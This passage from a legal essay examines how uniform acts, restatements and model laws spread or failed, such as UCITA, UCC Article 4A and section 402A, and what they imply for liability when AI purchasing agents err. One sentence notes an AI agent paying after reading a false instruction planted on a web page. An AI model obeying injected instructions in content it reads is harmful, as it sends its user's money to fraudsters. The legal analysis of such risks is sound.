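The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act began as a draft Article 2B of the Uniform Commercial Code, written jointly by the Commission and the American Law Institute. Software companies wanted a statute on licences because courts disagreed on whether customers were bound by terms they saw only after paying, such as those shown on a screen during installation. The draft generally upheld such terms if the customer could return the software for a refund. It also let a supplier disclaim most warranties and, within limits, disable a customer's software remotely in a dispute. Many of the Institute's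 members thought the draft favoured sellers, and the Institute withdrew in spring 1999. The Commission went ahead alone and made the draft a separate act under its new name.

Both sides were well organised. Software publishers and online services supported the act. Consumer groups, libraries, many state attorneys general and large business users, including insurers, opposed it. The business users' opposition mattered because they bought a great deal of software and had lobbyists in every state capital. They were better off without the act because courts often applied the ordinary law of sales to software, including its implied promise that goods are fit for normal use.

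Virginia and Maryland passed the act in 2000, both hoping to attract technology companies. Their decision could affect customers elsewhere, because a software company in any state could include a clause in its licence choosing Virginia law. Iowa responded the same year with what opponents called a "bomb-shelter" law, which lets a resident avoid such a clause and have the contract interpreted under Iowa law. West Virginia, North Carolina and Vermont followed by 2003, so twice as many states passed laws to block the act as adopted it.

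The Commission amended the act in 2002 to ban remote disabling and protect state consumer laws, but by then few legislators wanted to be associated with it. In 2003 the Commission withdrew its request for the American Bar Association's approval and stopped promoting the act.

Because the act failed in the other states, they lack a rule that would be useful now. The act binds a person to what their "electronic agent" does even if no individual knew about it. If two programs make a contract, a court may grant relief when the result came from fraud, "electronic mistake, or the like". The act doesn't cover gloves, but suppose the clinic's AI agent had bought 1,000 software licences instead of 100. A court in Virginia could consider undoing the purchase under a provision written for programs, while a court in Ohio would have to use the general law of mistake. This provision met little opposition,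 but it failed because it was part of a larger act that favoured one side.

### The wire-transfer rules that every state enacted

Every state has enacted Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, although it also divides losses between organised groups. It covers wire transfers between businesses and their banks and excludes consumer transfers that federal law covers.

Its main rule concerns a payment order that the customer did not send. Suppose a thief uses the clinic's login to wire $9,000 to an account abroad. A court would go through these steps:

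1. If the clinic authorised the order, or the law of agency binds it, the clinic pays.
2. If it did not, the court looks at the security procedure that the bank and the clinic agreed on to check orders. The clinic still pays if the procedure was "commercially reasonable" and the bank followed it in good faith. The bank must also have obeyed any written instruction from the clinic restricting which orders it could accept.
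3. Even then, the clinic gets its money back if it proves that the thief was not someone it had trusted with payments and did not get the login or access from a source the clinic controlled.
4. In every other case, the bank refunds the money with interest.

Whether a bank's security procedure is reasonable depends on the customer's size and usual payments, what the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. In 2009 thieves took $588,851 from Patco, a construction company in Maine, in six transfers. The bank's software had flagged the payments as risky, but nobody acted on the warnings. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the procedure was unreasonable. In 2010 thieves sent $440,000 from Choice Escrow, a property company in Missouri, to Cyprus. The company had declined the bank's offer of a system in which two employees approve each payment, and an appeals court ruled for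 the bank in 2014.

If the clinic turns down a procedure in which an employee approves each wire, because it wants its AI agent to pay without supervision, it is in much the same position as Choice Escrow. But Article 4A also gives the clinic a protection that the drafted contract texts do not. If the clinic tells its bank in writing not to accept any order above $1,000 and the bank sends $9,000 anyway, the bank cannot rely on the security procedure. The clinic would still have to show that it had not authorised the order and that agency law did not bind it, which again raises the dispute over whether an AI agent can have authority. A limit that the clinic gives only to its AI agent does not restrict the bank.

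Article 4A is also mostly mandatory on these points. A bank cannot use its standard terms to make the customer bear losses that the article puts on the bank.

### Why Article 4A spread

Before 1989 no statute covered most business wire transfers, and banks and their customers disliked the uncertainty. In one case, a Swiss bank failed to act on a telexed instruction to pay $27,000 for a ship's hire. The ship's owner cancelled the hire, and a trial court ordered the bank to pay about $2.1 million in lost profits. An appeals court reversed in 1982, but banks could see that a small transfer might lead to a very large claim. Under Article 4A a bank does not owe damages of this kind unless it has agreed to them in writing. In return, customers got a right to a refund that banks could not remove by contract. The official comment describes the result as "a careful and delicate balancing" of interests.

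The Federal Reserve also helped by adopting Article 4A for its own wire network from 1991. A state that delayed would then have kept a different law only for its banks' transfers outside that network.

The software act contained no exchange like the one between banks and customers, and business users could keep the existing law by doing nothing. So a rule that divides losses can pass if each side prefers the whole package to the law as it stands. Sellers like the one in the glove order are fairly content with existing law, because under the tool theory the clinic usually pays. To accept a rule like article 22 of the European Law Institute's Model Rules, they would need something in return, such as a reliable way to check an AI agent's spending limit.

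### Why a joint committee reopened it in 2026

In February 2026 the Uniform Law Commission announced a joint committee with the American Law Institute on losses from fraudulent cheques and wires. The committee is to work "on a fast track" and may propose amendments to Articles 3, 4 and 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, new official comments, or reports from the Code's editorial board. It began as a study and is not required to propose any changes.

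The announcement gives no reason for the hurry, but the 1989 rule does not handle newer kinds of fraud well. The security procedure protects against someone who pretends to be the customer, whereas fraudsters now often deceive the customer. If an email that seems to come from the glove seller gives new bank details, and the clinic's manager wires $9,000 to the impostor, the clinic authorised the payment and bears the loss at the first step. The receiving bank can generally rely on the account number even if the account is in a different name, unless it actually knows that the two do not match. Checking names would have slowed an automated system when the drafters wrote that rule, but banks can now do it almost instantly.

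When an AI agent pays after reading a false instruction on a web page, the problem is the same as with the deceived manager, since a correct password proves only that the order came from the clinic's system. The joint committee's mandate doesn't mention AI agents. But if the committee decides that banks should bear part of the loss when a customer is tricked into paying, courts would soon have to rule on whether software can be tricked.

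The committee also shows that a settled rule can become unsettled. Article 4A meets the tests of reach, adoption and, after 37 years, durability, but it has come under pressure because a smaller share of losses now comes from the kind of fraud it addresses.

### Obstacles, duties and losses

Eight of the fourteen texts mainly remove obstacles or give new kinds of record a legal form. They are the five UNCITRAL model laws, the 2005 Convention, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code. Six of these have each been adopted by between 13 and 88 countries or by about 30 or more American states. The other two, which are among the newest, have no enactments. Of the six texts that divide losses or impose duties, Article 4A and the act on fiduciary access spread, but the other four hardly did.

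Block-Lieb's *International Commercial Law and Innovation in Global Digital Markets* offers a history that helps explain this pattern. In the 1850s, operators had to stop telegrams at many European borders and translate them into the next country's system. Numerous treaties between neighbouring governments failed to solve the problem, and in 1865 France invited all nations to a conference. A common code was worth having whichever one they chose. Block-Lieb argues that digital markets also grew because of international law, not in spite of it. In her best examples, almost everyone gains from a shared answer. By contrast, a rule about who pays for 900 unwanted boxes of gloves always leaves somebody worse off than the opposite rule would.

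The strongest support for the idea comes from a single text, the 1996 Model Law. States have widely enacted it, but not the paragraphs of article 13 that allocate the risk of impostors, errors and duplicates. The comparison is good because the subject, drafters and legislatures are the same.

The act on fiduciary access spread after its drafters accepted the main demands of the internet companies that had blocked it. The Commission's 2014 version gave an executor broad access to a dead person's online accounts, including the contents of emails. Internet companies and privacy groups objected, and in 2015 bills failed in one state after another. The Commission negotiated with the companies and issued a revised act that July. An executor can now read messages only if the dead person consented, and a choice made in a company's own settings overrides a will. About three-quarters of the states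 passed the revised act within two and a half years. Executors and families, who had no comparable lobby, got less than the Commission had first proposed.

But losses do not explain every failure. According to the Uniform Law Commission's *Annual Report 2018/2019* (2019), the automated vehicles act requires a company to declare itself the "automated driving provider" for particular cars before a state will register them. The company is then the legal driver of those cars. This would be an excellent model for attribution, because one company would accept responsibility for a machine in advance and nobody would have to work out afterwards who was responsible. No state is known to have enacted the act. By 2019, more than 20 states had already written their own laws on self-driving cars and had little reason to start again.

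The personal data act met a similar obstacle. When the Commission approved it in July 2021, California already had a privacy statute and Virginia had just passed one. About 20 states have since enacted general privacy laws, which shows that legislatures were willing to impose duties on business, but most of them followed Virginia's model. A drafting body that takes several years to write a text can finish after states have settled on another approach.

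The 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code became controversial even though they cost no organised group money. They mostly set out how someone can own, transfer or borrow against a digital asset, and the banks and technology firms that took part supported them. Yet in March 2023 the governor of South Dakota vetoed them, arguing that a new definition of money would prepare the way for a government digital currency. Similar fears delayed bills elsewhere. New York enacted the amendments on 5 December 2025, according to LegiList's *A 3307*, a summary of the bill.

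### How private legislatures choose what to write

In *The Political Economy of Private Legislatures* (1995), Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott argued that most members of the American Law Institute and the Uniform Law Commission are part-time volunteers who know little about any particular subject, so they depend on the drafting committee and interest groups for information. If only one group takes part, the members hear no objections and approve precise rules that suit it. If groups compete, the members cannot tell who is right, so they tend to leave the law alone or approve vague standards that courts must interpret.

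Several of the texts fit the theory. The 2024 Model Law contains an unweighted test for attribution, an optional article on unexpected actions and nothing on liability, as the theory predicts when delegates disagree. Paul Stephan similarly argued in 1999 that the need for consensus pushes international bodies towards compromises that do little to make the law more predictable.

The software act fits Schwartz and Scott's model less well. Interest groups were already fighting over the act when the Commission approved a long, precise text that suited one side. A drafting committee that has spent years on a project has its own reasons to finish it, and the Commission's members may have trusted the committee over its critics. The opposing groups then won in the state legislatures, an outcome the model is not meant to explain.

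*An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws* (1996), by Larry Ribstein and Bruce Kobayashi, compared a large number of the Commission's proposals with the number of states that had enacted each. They thought that many proposals dealt with subjects on which states didn't need to agree, but that legislatures tended to enact the ones for which uniformity was valuable. On this account, Article 4A spread because a wire from Ohio to Texas needs one set of rules, and how it divided losses was secondary. The account also explains why states preferred their own rules for self-driving cars, which mostly stay on local roads. It does not explain why few states enacted the software act, since people routinely license software across state lines.

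Their test requires judging how valuable uniformity is for each subject, and it is easy to see more value in uniformity when a text has succeeded. It also counts an enactment as a vote for the text, but a busy legislature may pass a bill because nobody opposed it.

Other scholars, and some drafters, have rejected the view that drafting bodies are captured. Steven Harris and Charles Mooney, the Reporters for the revision of the Code's article on secured loans, defended its results in 1999 against the charge that lenders had dictated them. Edward Janger argued in 1998 that the process is most likely to fail when states race to the bottom, competing for business by offering the stronger party a better law. Something close to that happened with the software act. Virginia wanted to attract software companies, the companies could choose Virginia law for customers anywhere, and the other states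 had to pass statutes to protect their own residents.

An AI agent's supplier could try the same thing. If one state enacted a law protecting suppliers from claims over unexpected orders, suppliers would choose that state's law in their contracts. The clinic might then lose its claim even though its own legislature had never voted on the question.

### Texts that nobody drafted

The idea is hard to test because the fourteen texts are not a random sample. The Commission considers whether states would pass a text before it starts drafting, and UNCITRAL's delegates work by consensus, so both bodies tend to drop the most divisive questions early. UNCITRAL, for example, abandoned its principle on liability for automated systems before any parliament could reject it. Legislatures have therefore had fewer chances to reject texts that divide losses. Article 4A reached legislatures after its drafters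 had struck a bargain, so we can learn little from its success about loss rules that lack one.

Drafters also tend to follow states that are already moving. In its 2018/2019 report, the Commission said it had amended its act on notaries because of a "rapidly emerging trend" towards witnessing signatures by video. Eight states had enacted the amended act by the following summer. Demand for those statutes existed before the Commission's text, though the text may have improved them. The Commission reported 80 enactments from 193 bills in 2019, or 41 per cent, but its commissioners choose the states in which to seek enactment.

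Congress can also encourage states to enact a uniform act. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of June 2000, a state can generally replace the federal rules on electronic signatures by passing the official text of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. This gave states that wanted to keep control of the subject a strong reason to act quickly. In 2018 Congress gave states that had enacted the Commission's act on inherited land a preference for certain federal farm loans. No such incentive exists for any text on AI agents.

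The texts' ages also distort the comparison. The Model Law on Electronic Commerce has had 30 years to reach 88 States, and the Marshall Islands was added to the list only in 2025. The 2017 text on transferable records had 13 States after eight years. It is too early to call the 2024 Model Law a failure by comparison, but it is harder to persuade legislatures to adopt its rule on attribution than a rule that makes a digital bill of lading valid. Exporters know that paper slows them down, whereas few businesses have yet lost a case because it was unclear whose act an AI agent's order was.

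### Enacted is not the same as uniform

A long list of enactments can hide considerable differences between the laws on it. Of the 171 jurisdictions on UNCITRAL's list for the 1996 Model Law, 53 are American states and territories that passed a different text, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The signatures list includes a Peruvian law from 2000, a year before UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law said to have influenced it. Of the 13 States listed for transferable records, China's law covers only bills of lading and Mauritius's only bills of exchange. UNCITRAL describes the British, Chinese and Marshall Islands laws as influenced by the text, not as enacting it. It warns that its lists are only indicative and that readers must check each statute for departures from the model.

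American uniform acts also vary from state to state, though usually less. California was one of the first two states to pass the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, but it excluded many consumer notices and made it harder for a company to hide a customer's agreement to electronic dealing in a paper form. In the table of enactments, California counts the same as a state that passed the act unchanged.

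For a seller that deals with AI agents in many places, these differences can matter more than the number of enactments. Suppose ten countries pass the Commonwealth text over the next decade. Three might drop the rule on unexpected actions, two copy it with the extra words about what the buyer could reasonably have expected, and five go back to UNCITRAL's wording. All ten would be listed as having enacted the 2024 rules, but the glove seller would still have to read ten statutes to find out when it could hold a buyer to an order for 1,000 boxes.

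## How restatements and principles fared with courts

A judge can adopt a rule from a restatement or a set of principles while deciding a case, without any action by a legislature. Suppose the glove seller sues the clinic in a state with no statute on AI agents. The seller's lawyer cites a section of a restatement, the clinic's lawyer cites older decisions that conflict with it, and the judge chooses between them. If the state's highest court adopts the section, lower courts there have to follow it. The rule also applies to the seller and the clinic, even though they made their contract before the court adopted it.

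Wood (2026), the American Law Institute's Director, wrote to two senators that restatements are secondary sources, which help judges but cannot displace a statute or a precedent. The Institute approves the rules and the comments that explain them, but the notes that follow are the work of the Reporters, a few professors, and do not carry its approval.

Principles can enter the law in the same way. The introduction to the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* acknowledges that such a text "is not the law unless and until a court adopts it". A court may apply the text as a rule, use it to interpret older law, or ignore it.

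### Section 402A and the cases behind it

The Institute's greatest success with courts is section 402A of its second restatement of torts, on defective products. Before the 1960s, an American injured by a defective product often had no good claim. Generally, only the person who had bought the product from the defendant could sue in contract, and the seller could disclaim liability in the small print. A negligence claim required proof of carelessness. Under section 402A, a business that sells a defective and unreasonably dangerous product is liable for the physical harm it causes, even if the business took all possible care and never dealt with the victim.

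The Reporter, William Prosser, proposed this rule in 1961 and 1962 only for food and products for intimate bodily use, but the version that the Institute approved in 1964 and published in 1965 covered every product. Prosser attached a list of forty cases to show that courts were already moving that way, and nobody questioned it for two decades. *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025) recounts that George Priest, a Yale law professor, read the cases and found that three clearly supported strict liability for products and five others possibly did. In the other 32, courts had only relaxed the limits on who could sue, and had based liability on negligence or on a seller's implied promises.

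Fourteen states adopted section 402A within three years, and about three times as many had after a decade. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act spread faster, but it mostly removed an obstacle. Section 402A moved the cost of injuries from consumers to manufacturers, a kind of change that legislatures tend to avoid.

Priest's explanation is that legal scholars had largely agreed on the policy by the late 1950s. They argued that manufacturers could prevent accidents more easily than consumers and could spread the cost through prices. The Institute had a conservative reputation, so its approval made the rule respectable, and lawyers soon began to bring cases under it. Manufacturers' lawyers raised no serious objection. Priest thinks they expected the section to cover only manufacturing defects, for which victims usually won compensation anyway.

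Keith Hylton, another law professor, has suggested that the Institute may have deliberately hastened a change that was already under way. The 32 weaker cases give his view some support, because the judges in them bent older rules to help injured people, though they did not adopt Prosser's rule. Prosser exaggerated how far courts had gone, but he seems to have been right about where they were heading.

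### The dispute over design defects

A product can be dangerous because one copy was badly made or because every copy has the same poor design. Section 402A did not define "defect" or distinguish between these two kinds of defect. Of the 54 examples in its comments, 51 concerned manufacturing flaws. But from the late 1960s, courts also applied the section to designs and warnings.

Courts had trouble agreeing on a test for defective design. Some asked whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, while others weighed its risks against its usefulness. If a power saw was sold without a blade guard, a court using the consumer test might find no defect because every buyer expects an exposed blade to cut, while a court weighing risks might find one because a guard is cheap. *Products Liability*, a note in the Villanova Law Review about a Pennsylvania decision, described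 widespread confusion over design cases and asked whether manufacturers there would become absolutely liable.

In 1998 the American Law Institute replaced section 402A with a separate restatement on product liability. The *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* divides defects into manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings, each with its own standard. In a design case, the victim generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which often means paying an engineer to testify. *Congruity of Second and Third Torts Restatements* (2009) describes the change as a retreat from the high point of strict liability.

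Courts did not follow the 1998 text as readily as they had followed section 402A. Iowa's highest court adopted the 1998 text's approach to design in 2002, but Pennsylvania's declined to do so in 2014. Wisconsin's legislature passed its own statute. The State Bar of Wisconsin reports that the state's highest court read that statute as combining elements of both restatements, and that this reading revived a consumer test many lawyers had thought no longer applied.

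Strict liability for manufacturing flaws passes the four tests of a settled rule in most of the United States. Strict liability for designs fails the first test, because there is no common answer to what makes a design defective. AI agents mostly raise questions of design, because a supplier normally gives every customer the same software and a single bad copy is rarely the problem.

*Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, an article featured on the American Law Institute's blog, criticises the 1998 text for defining a malfunction as a departure from the product's intended design, which it argues in effect discards the consumer test. In the case of the AI agent that let the clinic's refrigerator warm up and spoiled its vaccines, the consumer test would favour the clinic if the court treated the software as a product, because any user would expect the vaccines to stay cold.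 Identifying the design that the software departed from is much harder, since nobody specified its individual decisions. The glove order falls outside both restatements because it caused no physical harm.

### The Principles of the Law of Software Contracts

After the uniform act on software licences failed, the Institute tried again with the Principles of the Law of Software Contracts. *What's Software Got To Do with It* traces the Principles back to the dispute over that act. The Institute approved them in May 2009 and published them in 2010.

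The Reporters, Hillman and O'Rourke (2010), explain that the Principles cover how a customer agrees to standard terms on a screen, what a vendor promises about its software, and when the vendor may disable the software remotely. The most controversial rule, at least among vendors, was a promise that the software has no serious hidden defects that the vendor knows about when supplying it. The vendor cannot disclaim this promise.

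That rule could have helped the clinic if the supplier knew from earlier complaints that its software sometimes ignored quantity limits but sold it without a warning. Under the Principles, a clause excluding all warranties would not defeat the clinic's claim. The rule would not help the clinic if the supplier didn't know about the problem.

Courts seem to have made little use of the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Software Contracts*, although nobody appears to have published a count of the decisions that cite it. The *Principles* is meant to help judges in software disputes, yet no state's highest court appears to have adopted its rule on hidden defects. This apparent lack of adoption is weaker evidence of failure than rejected bills would be, because a judge can borrow an argument from a text without adopting it.

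Courts probably neglected the Principles partly because judges already had a statute to use. Many courts apply the sales article of the Uniform Commercial Code to software, and that article generally lets a seller disclaim implied promises about quality. A judge who considers the Code binding can't replace its rule with a stricter one from the Institute. Supporters of the Principles can argue that the stricter rule departs less from existing law than it seems to, because a seller who conceals a known defect may already be liable for fraud, but a customer who can prove fraud also has less need of the Principles.

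### The English statement on cryptoassets

In 2019 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which later drafted the statement on AI harms, asked whether a cryptoasset, such as a bitcoin, can be property, and whether a smart contract, an agreement that a computer program carries out at least in part, can bind the parties. English courts had barely considered either question. The Taskforce published its proposed questions in May and received more than 140 written responses. Four barristers then wrote the answers, with comments from 29 expert consultees.

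The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Legal statement on cryptoassets and smart contracts* (2019) was not meant to reform the law. At its launch on 18 November, the Taskforce's chair, Vos (2019), in *The Launch of the Legal Statement on the Status of Cryptoassets*, said the drafters' work was "not about what they would like English law to be". Vos, then a senior judge, made clear in his foreword that neither he nor the Taskforce endorsed the statement's contents. It therefore had less formal backing than a restatement.

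Whether bitcoin is property matters most when somebody steals it or an exchange fails. An owner can usually reclaim property ahead of a bankrupt company's ordinary creditors. A judge in a Victorian case had remarked that personal property is either a thing someone can physically possess or a right, such as a debt, that someone can enforce in court, and a bitcoin is neither. The drafters concluded that the remark did not exclude new kinds of property. They relied instead on a 1965 House of Lords decision, under which property must be definable, identifiable by other people, capable of passing to them, and reasonably permanent. They concluded that cryptoassets are in principle property and that ordinary contract law could deal with smart contracts.

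A High Court judge used the statement 25 days after its launch. Hackers had locked a company's computers, and its insurer had paid them about $950,000 in bitcoin for the key to unlock them. The insurer traced 96 of the 109.25 bitcoins to an account at an exchange and asked the court to freeze them. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020), Mr Justice Bryan adopted the statement's reasoning on the Victorian case, held that the bitcoins were property, and granted the order. Two earlier English decisions had assumed this without fully explaining why. In *Legal Statement on Cryptoassets and Smart Contracts receives first judicial approval*, Quest, who helped draft the statement, and Jones identify the judgment as the first to refer to it.

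The speed is impressive, but the hackers did not appear, so nobody argued the other side, and at that stage the insurer had to show only a serious issue for trial. A 2020 New Zealand decision is better evidence of the statement's influence because the court heard both sides. Customers of a failed exchange, Cryptopia, wanted their coins back, while its other creditors wanted the coins shared among everyone. The court relied on the statement, among other sources, and held that the coins were the customers' property. *Contracts, just smarter* (Vos, 2022) reported that courts in various jurisdictions had approved the statement.

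Parliament still legislated, after the Law Commission recommended in June 2023 that a statute confirm the position and published a draft bill the following year. *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* (Law Commission, 2025) explains that some uncertainty remained because no higher court had ruled definitively. The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (UK Parliament, 2025) has one operative rule, that a thing may be property even if it is neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action, the legal names for the two Victorian categories. The Act doesn't declare that any particular cryptoasset is property, and courts still have to work out the limits of the new category. Smart contracts needed no such Act because, as the Law Commission had advised in 2021, existing law could accommodate them.

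The drafters' view that cryptoassets were property took six years to go from a legal opinion to a statute. It helped that exchanges, investors and victims of theft mostly benefited from having the question settled that way, and that no organised industry stood to lose.

### State laws against the insurance restatement

Liability insurers stood to lose from the Institute's restatement of liability insurance. The project began in 2010 as a set of principles. By 2014 the Council and members had approved 34 sections, more than half the planned text. The Institute then converted the project into a restatement and discarded those approvals so it could judge the sections again by the stricter standard for restatements. In *Restating or Reshaping the Law*, Schwartz and Appel call the conversion unprecedented. They argue that the final text still contained new rules, nearly all of which would cost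 insurers money, and that many members who voted knew little about insurance.

Both are defence lawyers who took part in the project. They accept that a restatement may properly include minority rules, but they object to how many this one includes and to the fact that those rules mostly favour one side. Feinman (2021) defends the project, arguing that its rules concern questions legislatures have not settled. Courts have to answer those questions anyway, and a legislature can replace the answer.

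Some legislatures objected before the Institute had published the text. Ohio and Michigan passed laws against it in 2018, and North Dakota and Arkansas did so in 2019. According to the law firm Robins Kaplan, Ohio's statute declares that the restatement "does not constitute the public policy of this state". No state had previously legislated against an entire restatement. IADC, an association of defence lawyers, counted at least five such states after Texas joined them. Legislatures in Indiana, Louisiana and Kentucky passed resolutions against it.

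Courts elsewhere have treated the insurance restatement much like any other. One disputed provision, section 21, covers insurers that pay for a customer's legal defence and later establish that the policy did not cover the claim. Under it, the insurer generally can't get the money back unless the policy or a later agreement allows it. According to the American Law Institute, federal trial courts in Wisconsin, Georgia and Indiana have followed that rule. Nevada's Supreme Court considered it but allowed insurers to recover the money.

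The statutes rejecting the restatement may matter less in court than they appear to, because an Ohio judge can still read the decisions behind section 21 and reach the same result without relying on the restatement. But the statutes show that an industry that dislikes a rule can persuade legislators to reject the text containing it. If the Institute wrote a restatement that made suppliers liable for their AI agents' errors, software companies could try the same.

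### Consumer contracts and copyright

Consumer advocates led the opposition to the restatement of consumer contracts. Under the 2019 draft, standard terms bound customers who had reasonable notice of them and a chance to review them, even if they hadn't read them. In return, courts would police unfair and deceptive terms. More than twenty state attorneys general objected that this would weaken consumers' rights, and some scholars disputed the Reporters' count of the cases supporting it. Business groups disliked other parts. At the annual meeting in May 2019, members approved only the first section, and in 2022 they approved a revised text.

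The rule on notice will matter for AI agents because a digital assistant may accept a trader's terms that its user never sees. The trader can argue that the assistant processed the terms in full, but a court would have to decide whether notice to the software counts as notice to the user.

Copyright owners led the opposition to the copyright restatement, which the Institute approved in May 2025. Copyright law is mostly federal statute, and critics had asked since the project's early years why anyone should restate what Congress had already written. Wood answers that the statute leaves questions to judges, and that earlier restatements covered subjects with important federal statutes, such as trade marks and foreign relations.

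The resignations came in spring 2025, shortly before the final vote. Wolters Kluwer's *Mass Resignations Call into Question Legitimacy of ALI Copyright Restatement* collects the letters. Four prominent copyright professors complained of a "revisionist agenda". An association of intellectual property owners objected that the text often adopted minority interpretations without clearly identifying the majority rule. If that is accurate, the Reporters broke the Institute's handbook, which requires a restatement that rejects a majority rule to do so openly. Wood maintains that the text describes competing views and contrary authority. Since these claims concern particular sections, a court can check them against the cases.

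Thom Tillis and Adam Schiff, who lead the U.S. Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property (2026), sent Wood fourteen questions on 19 February 2026. They wrote that over a third of the participants had resigned and asked whether the Institute had considered turning the project into principles. Bloomberg Law's *Senators Attack Objectivity of ALI's New Copyright Restatement* (2026) traces the figure to a blog post by the head of the Copyright Alliance, a copyright owners' group. He had also resigned, and he said in a statement reproduced by Currier (2026) that about half of the advisers and liaisons had left or were leaving.

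Wood replied in March that 23 of more than 180 participants had resigned, or about 13 per cent. Her total includes more than 120 Institute members who had joined a consultative group, and roughly 60 appointed advisers and representatives of interested organisations. If all 23 came from the smaller group, more than a third of it resigned, so both figures may be right. Wood also refused to add a disclaimer, because a restatement represents the Institute's view and not that of every participant.

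It is too early to know whether the resignations will make courts trust the copyright restatement less. Judges who distrust restatements can already quote Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in 2015 that modern ones "must be used with caution" because their drafters had begun to set out the law as they wanted it to be.

### Is it too early to write rules for AI agents?

Critics of early drafting can combine Scalia's warning with the shortage of cases on AI agents. Their argument has four steps:

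1. A restatement has to rest on decided cases.
2. Courts have decided few cases about AI agents.
3. Anyone who writes rules for AI agents now must therefore invent them.
4. Invented rules lack authority, so courts should not follow them and probably will not.

The Institute largely accepts that a restatement needs cases behind it, which is why its project on AI liability is a set of principles. But those cases need not all be direct precedents. Three clear precedents were enough for section 402A, and the drafters of the cryptoasset statement had even less direct authority. Both could also draw on a larger body of neighbouring law. Prosser had decades of cases on food and cars, and the English drafters had decisions on unusual assets, such as milk quotas and carbon allowances.

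Courts have decided few cases about AI agents, though there is no official count. As of early December 2026, no reported decision appears to determine whether a buyer is bound by an AI agent's mistaken purchase, or who must bear the resulting loss. Among the nearest decisions, *Quoine* involved programs that followed fixed rules, and *Moffatt* involved a chatbot that gave information but bought nothing. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity involved an AI shopping agent, but the appeals court decided only a preliminary question about computer intrusion.

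*How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies* (Stone 2026) describes another AI case, a pending New York suit in which a woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs to show her in sexually explicit images. Her claims include defective design, manufacturing defect and failure to warn, the same three categories as in the 1998 restatement. Even a clear ruling in that case would do little to settle who pays when an AI agent orders unwanted gloves.

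The weakest part of the argument is the claim that having few cases means inventing rules. Courts have no cases on gloves ordered by AI agents, but they have many on employees who exceeded their instructions and on sellers who noticed a buyer's mistake. A drafter can explain how those decisions apply, as the English barristers did with the Victorian case on property. This works best where the older cases support the same rule. All the main theories would protect the clinic if the seller had seen its limit of 100 boxes, so a drafter could write that rule today without inventing much. If the limit was hidden from the seller, the theories give different results, and any single rule would be a choice about who should lose money. The UK Taskforce met a similar difficulty in its draft on AI harms, where it accepted that there was little precedent and reasoned by analogy.

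The record of earlier texts does not support the idea that courts ignore invented rules:

| Text | Support in earlier cases | Who stood to lose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 402A (1965) | Three clear cases, many loosely related ones | Manufacturers, who did not seriously object | About 42 states adopted it within roughly a decade |
| Software Principles (2010) | Mixed, and the sales statute pointed the other way on warranties | Software vendors, who objected | Little sign of adoption |
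| Cryptoasset statement (2019) | Two English cases that assumed the answer | No organised group | The High Court used it within weeks, and an Act followed in 2025 |
| Liability insurance restatement (2019) | Many cases, divided on some points | Insurers, who objected | Some courts followed it, and at least five states legislated against it |

The two texts with the least direct support in existing cases did best. Organised opposition explains the results better than a lack of cases does, although four texts are too few to prove it. The sample is also skewed, since people remember section 402A because it succeeded. Section 402A succeeded partly because manufacturers misjudged how far courts would take it. Software companies are unlikely to make the same mistake, since several AI companies have staff in the Institute's current project.

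A better reason to be cautious about writing rules early is that courts may apply them to things the drafters had not considered. Section 402A dealt well with contaminated food. Courts then applied the same few words to the design of cars and machines, and the Institute took 34 years to write a replacement, on which states still disagree. A rule for AI agents written with shopping assistants in mind could govern software that negotiates leases or trades electricity. Drafters can reduce that risk by stating which uses they considered and leaving the rest to other law.

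Waiting for more cases is also risky because they may not come. The clinic's $2,700 would not pay for a lawsuit in most places, and its contract with a platform may send the dispute to private arbitration, which creates no precedent. Merchants and suppliers may refund the customers who complain loudest. *Moffatt* reached a published decision because British Columbia has a cheap online tribunal for small claims. A drafting body that waited for settled case law on small purchases could wait for decades, while AI agents made millions of those purchases.

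## What statutes and regulators have done instead

A legislature could decide, without waiting for a dispute to reach court, that the supplier pays whenever an AI agent ignores a quantity limit. That rule would bind the clinic, the seller, the supplier and the developer. No legislature in the European Union or the United States appears to have done this. Lawmakers have instead worked on related problems: dangerous products, excuses that defendants offer in court, and the design of shopping software. The resulting laws have more force than a model law or restatement has when it is published, but none of them would return the clinic's $2,700.

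### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives on the same day. Directives are EU laws that each member state has to carry out through its own legislation. One proposal revised the rules on defective products, and the other, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with claims that depend on somebody's carelessness.

The AI Liability Directive would have made existing claims easier to prove without creating new ones. A court could have ordered a company to disclose records about a high-risk AI system, a category in the EU's AI Act that includes software for hiring and credit scoring. The court would also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's breach of duty and the AI system's output if the claimant proved that the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and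 that the output had caused the damage. For systems outside the high-risk category, such as a shopping agent, the presumption would have applied only if the link was excessively difficult to prove.

Companies as well as individuals could have used these rules, but national law would still have determined which losses counted. In the earlier example, the clinic's AI agent told a marketplace that a rival had stopped making gloves, and the rival lost $5,000 in sales. The proposed directive might have helped the rival in France, where courts compensate financial harm caused by carelessness much as they do other harm. It would have done little in Germany, where the general rule on civil wrongs does not protect purely financial interests. The proposal did not cover the clinic's claim against its own supplier, because that claim rests on a contract.

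The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states' ministers had voted on it. Business groups had argued that the AI Act and the new rules on products were enough. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the Parliament, objected and blamed industry lobbying. On the day of the announcement, the American Vice President, JD Vance, criticised European technology regulation at a summit in Paris, but the Commission denied that it had given in to American pressure. It promised to consider a new proposal or a different approach, but no replacement appears to have followed.

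### The new Product Liability Directive

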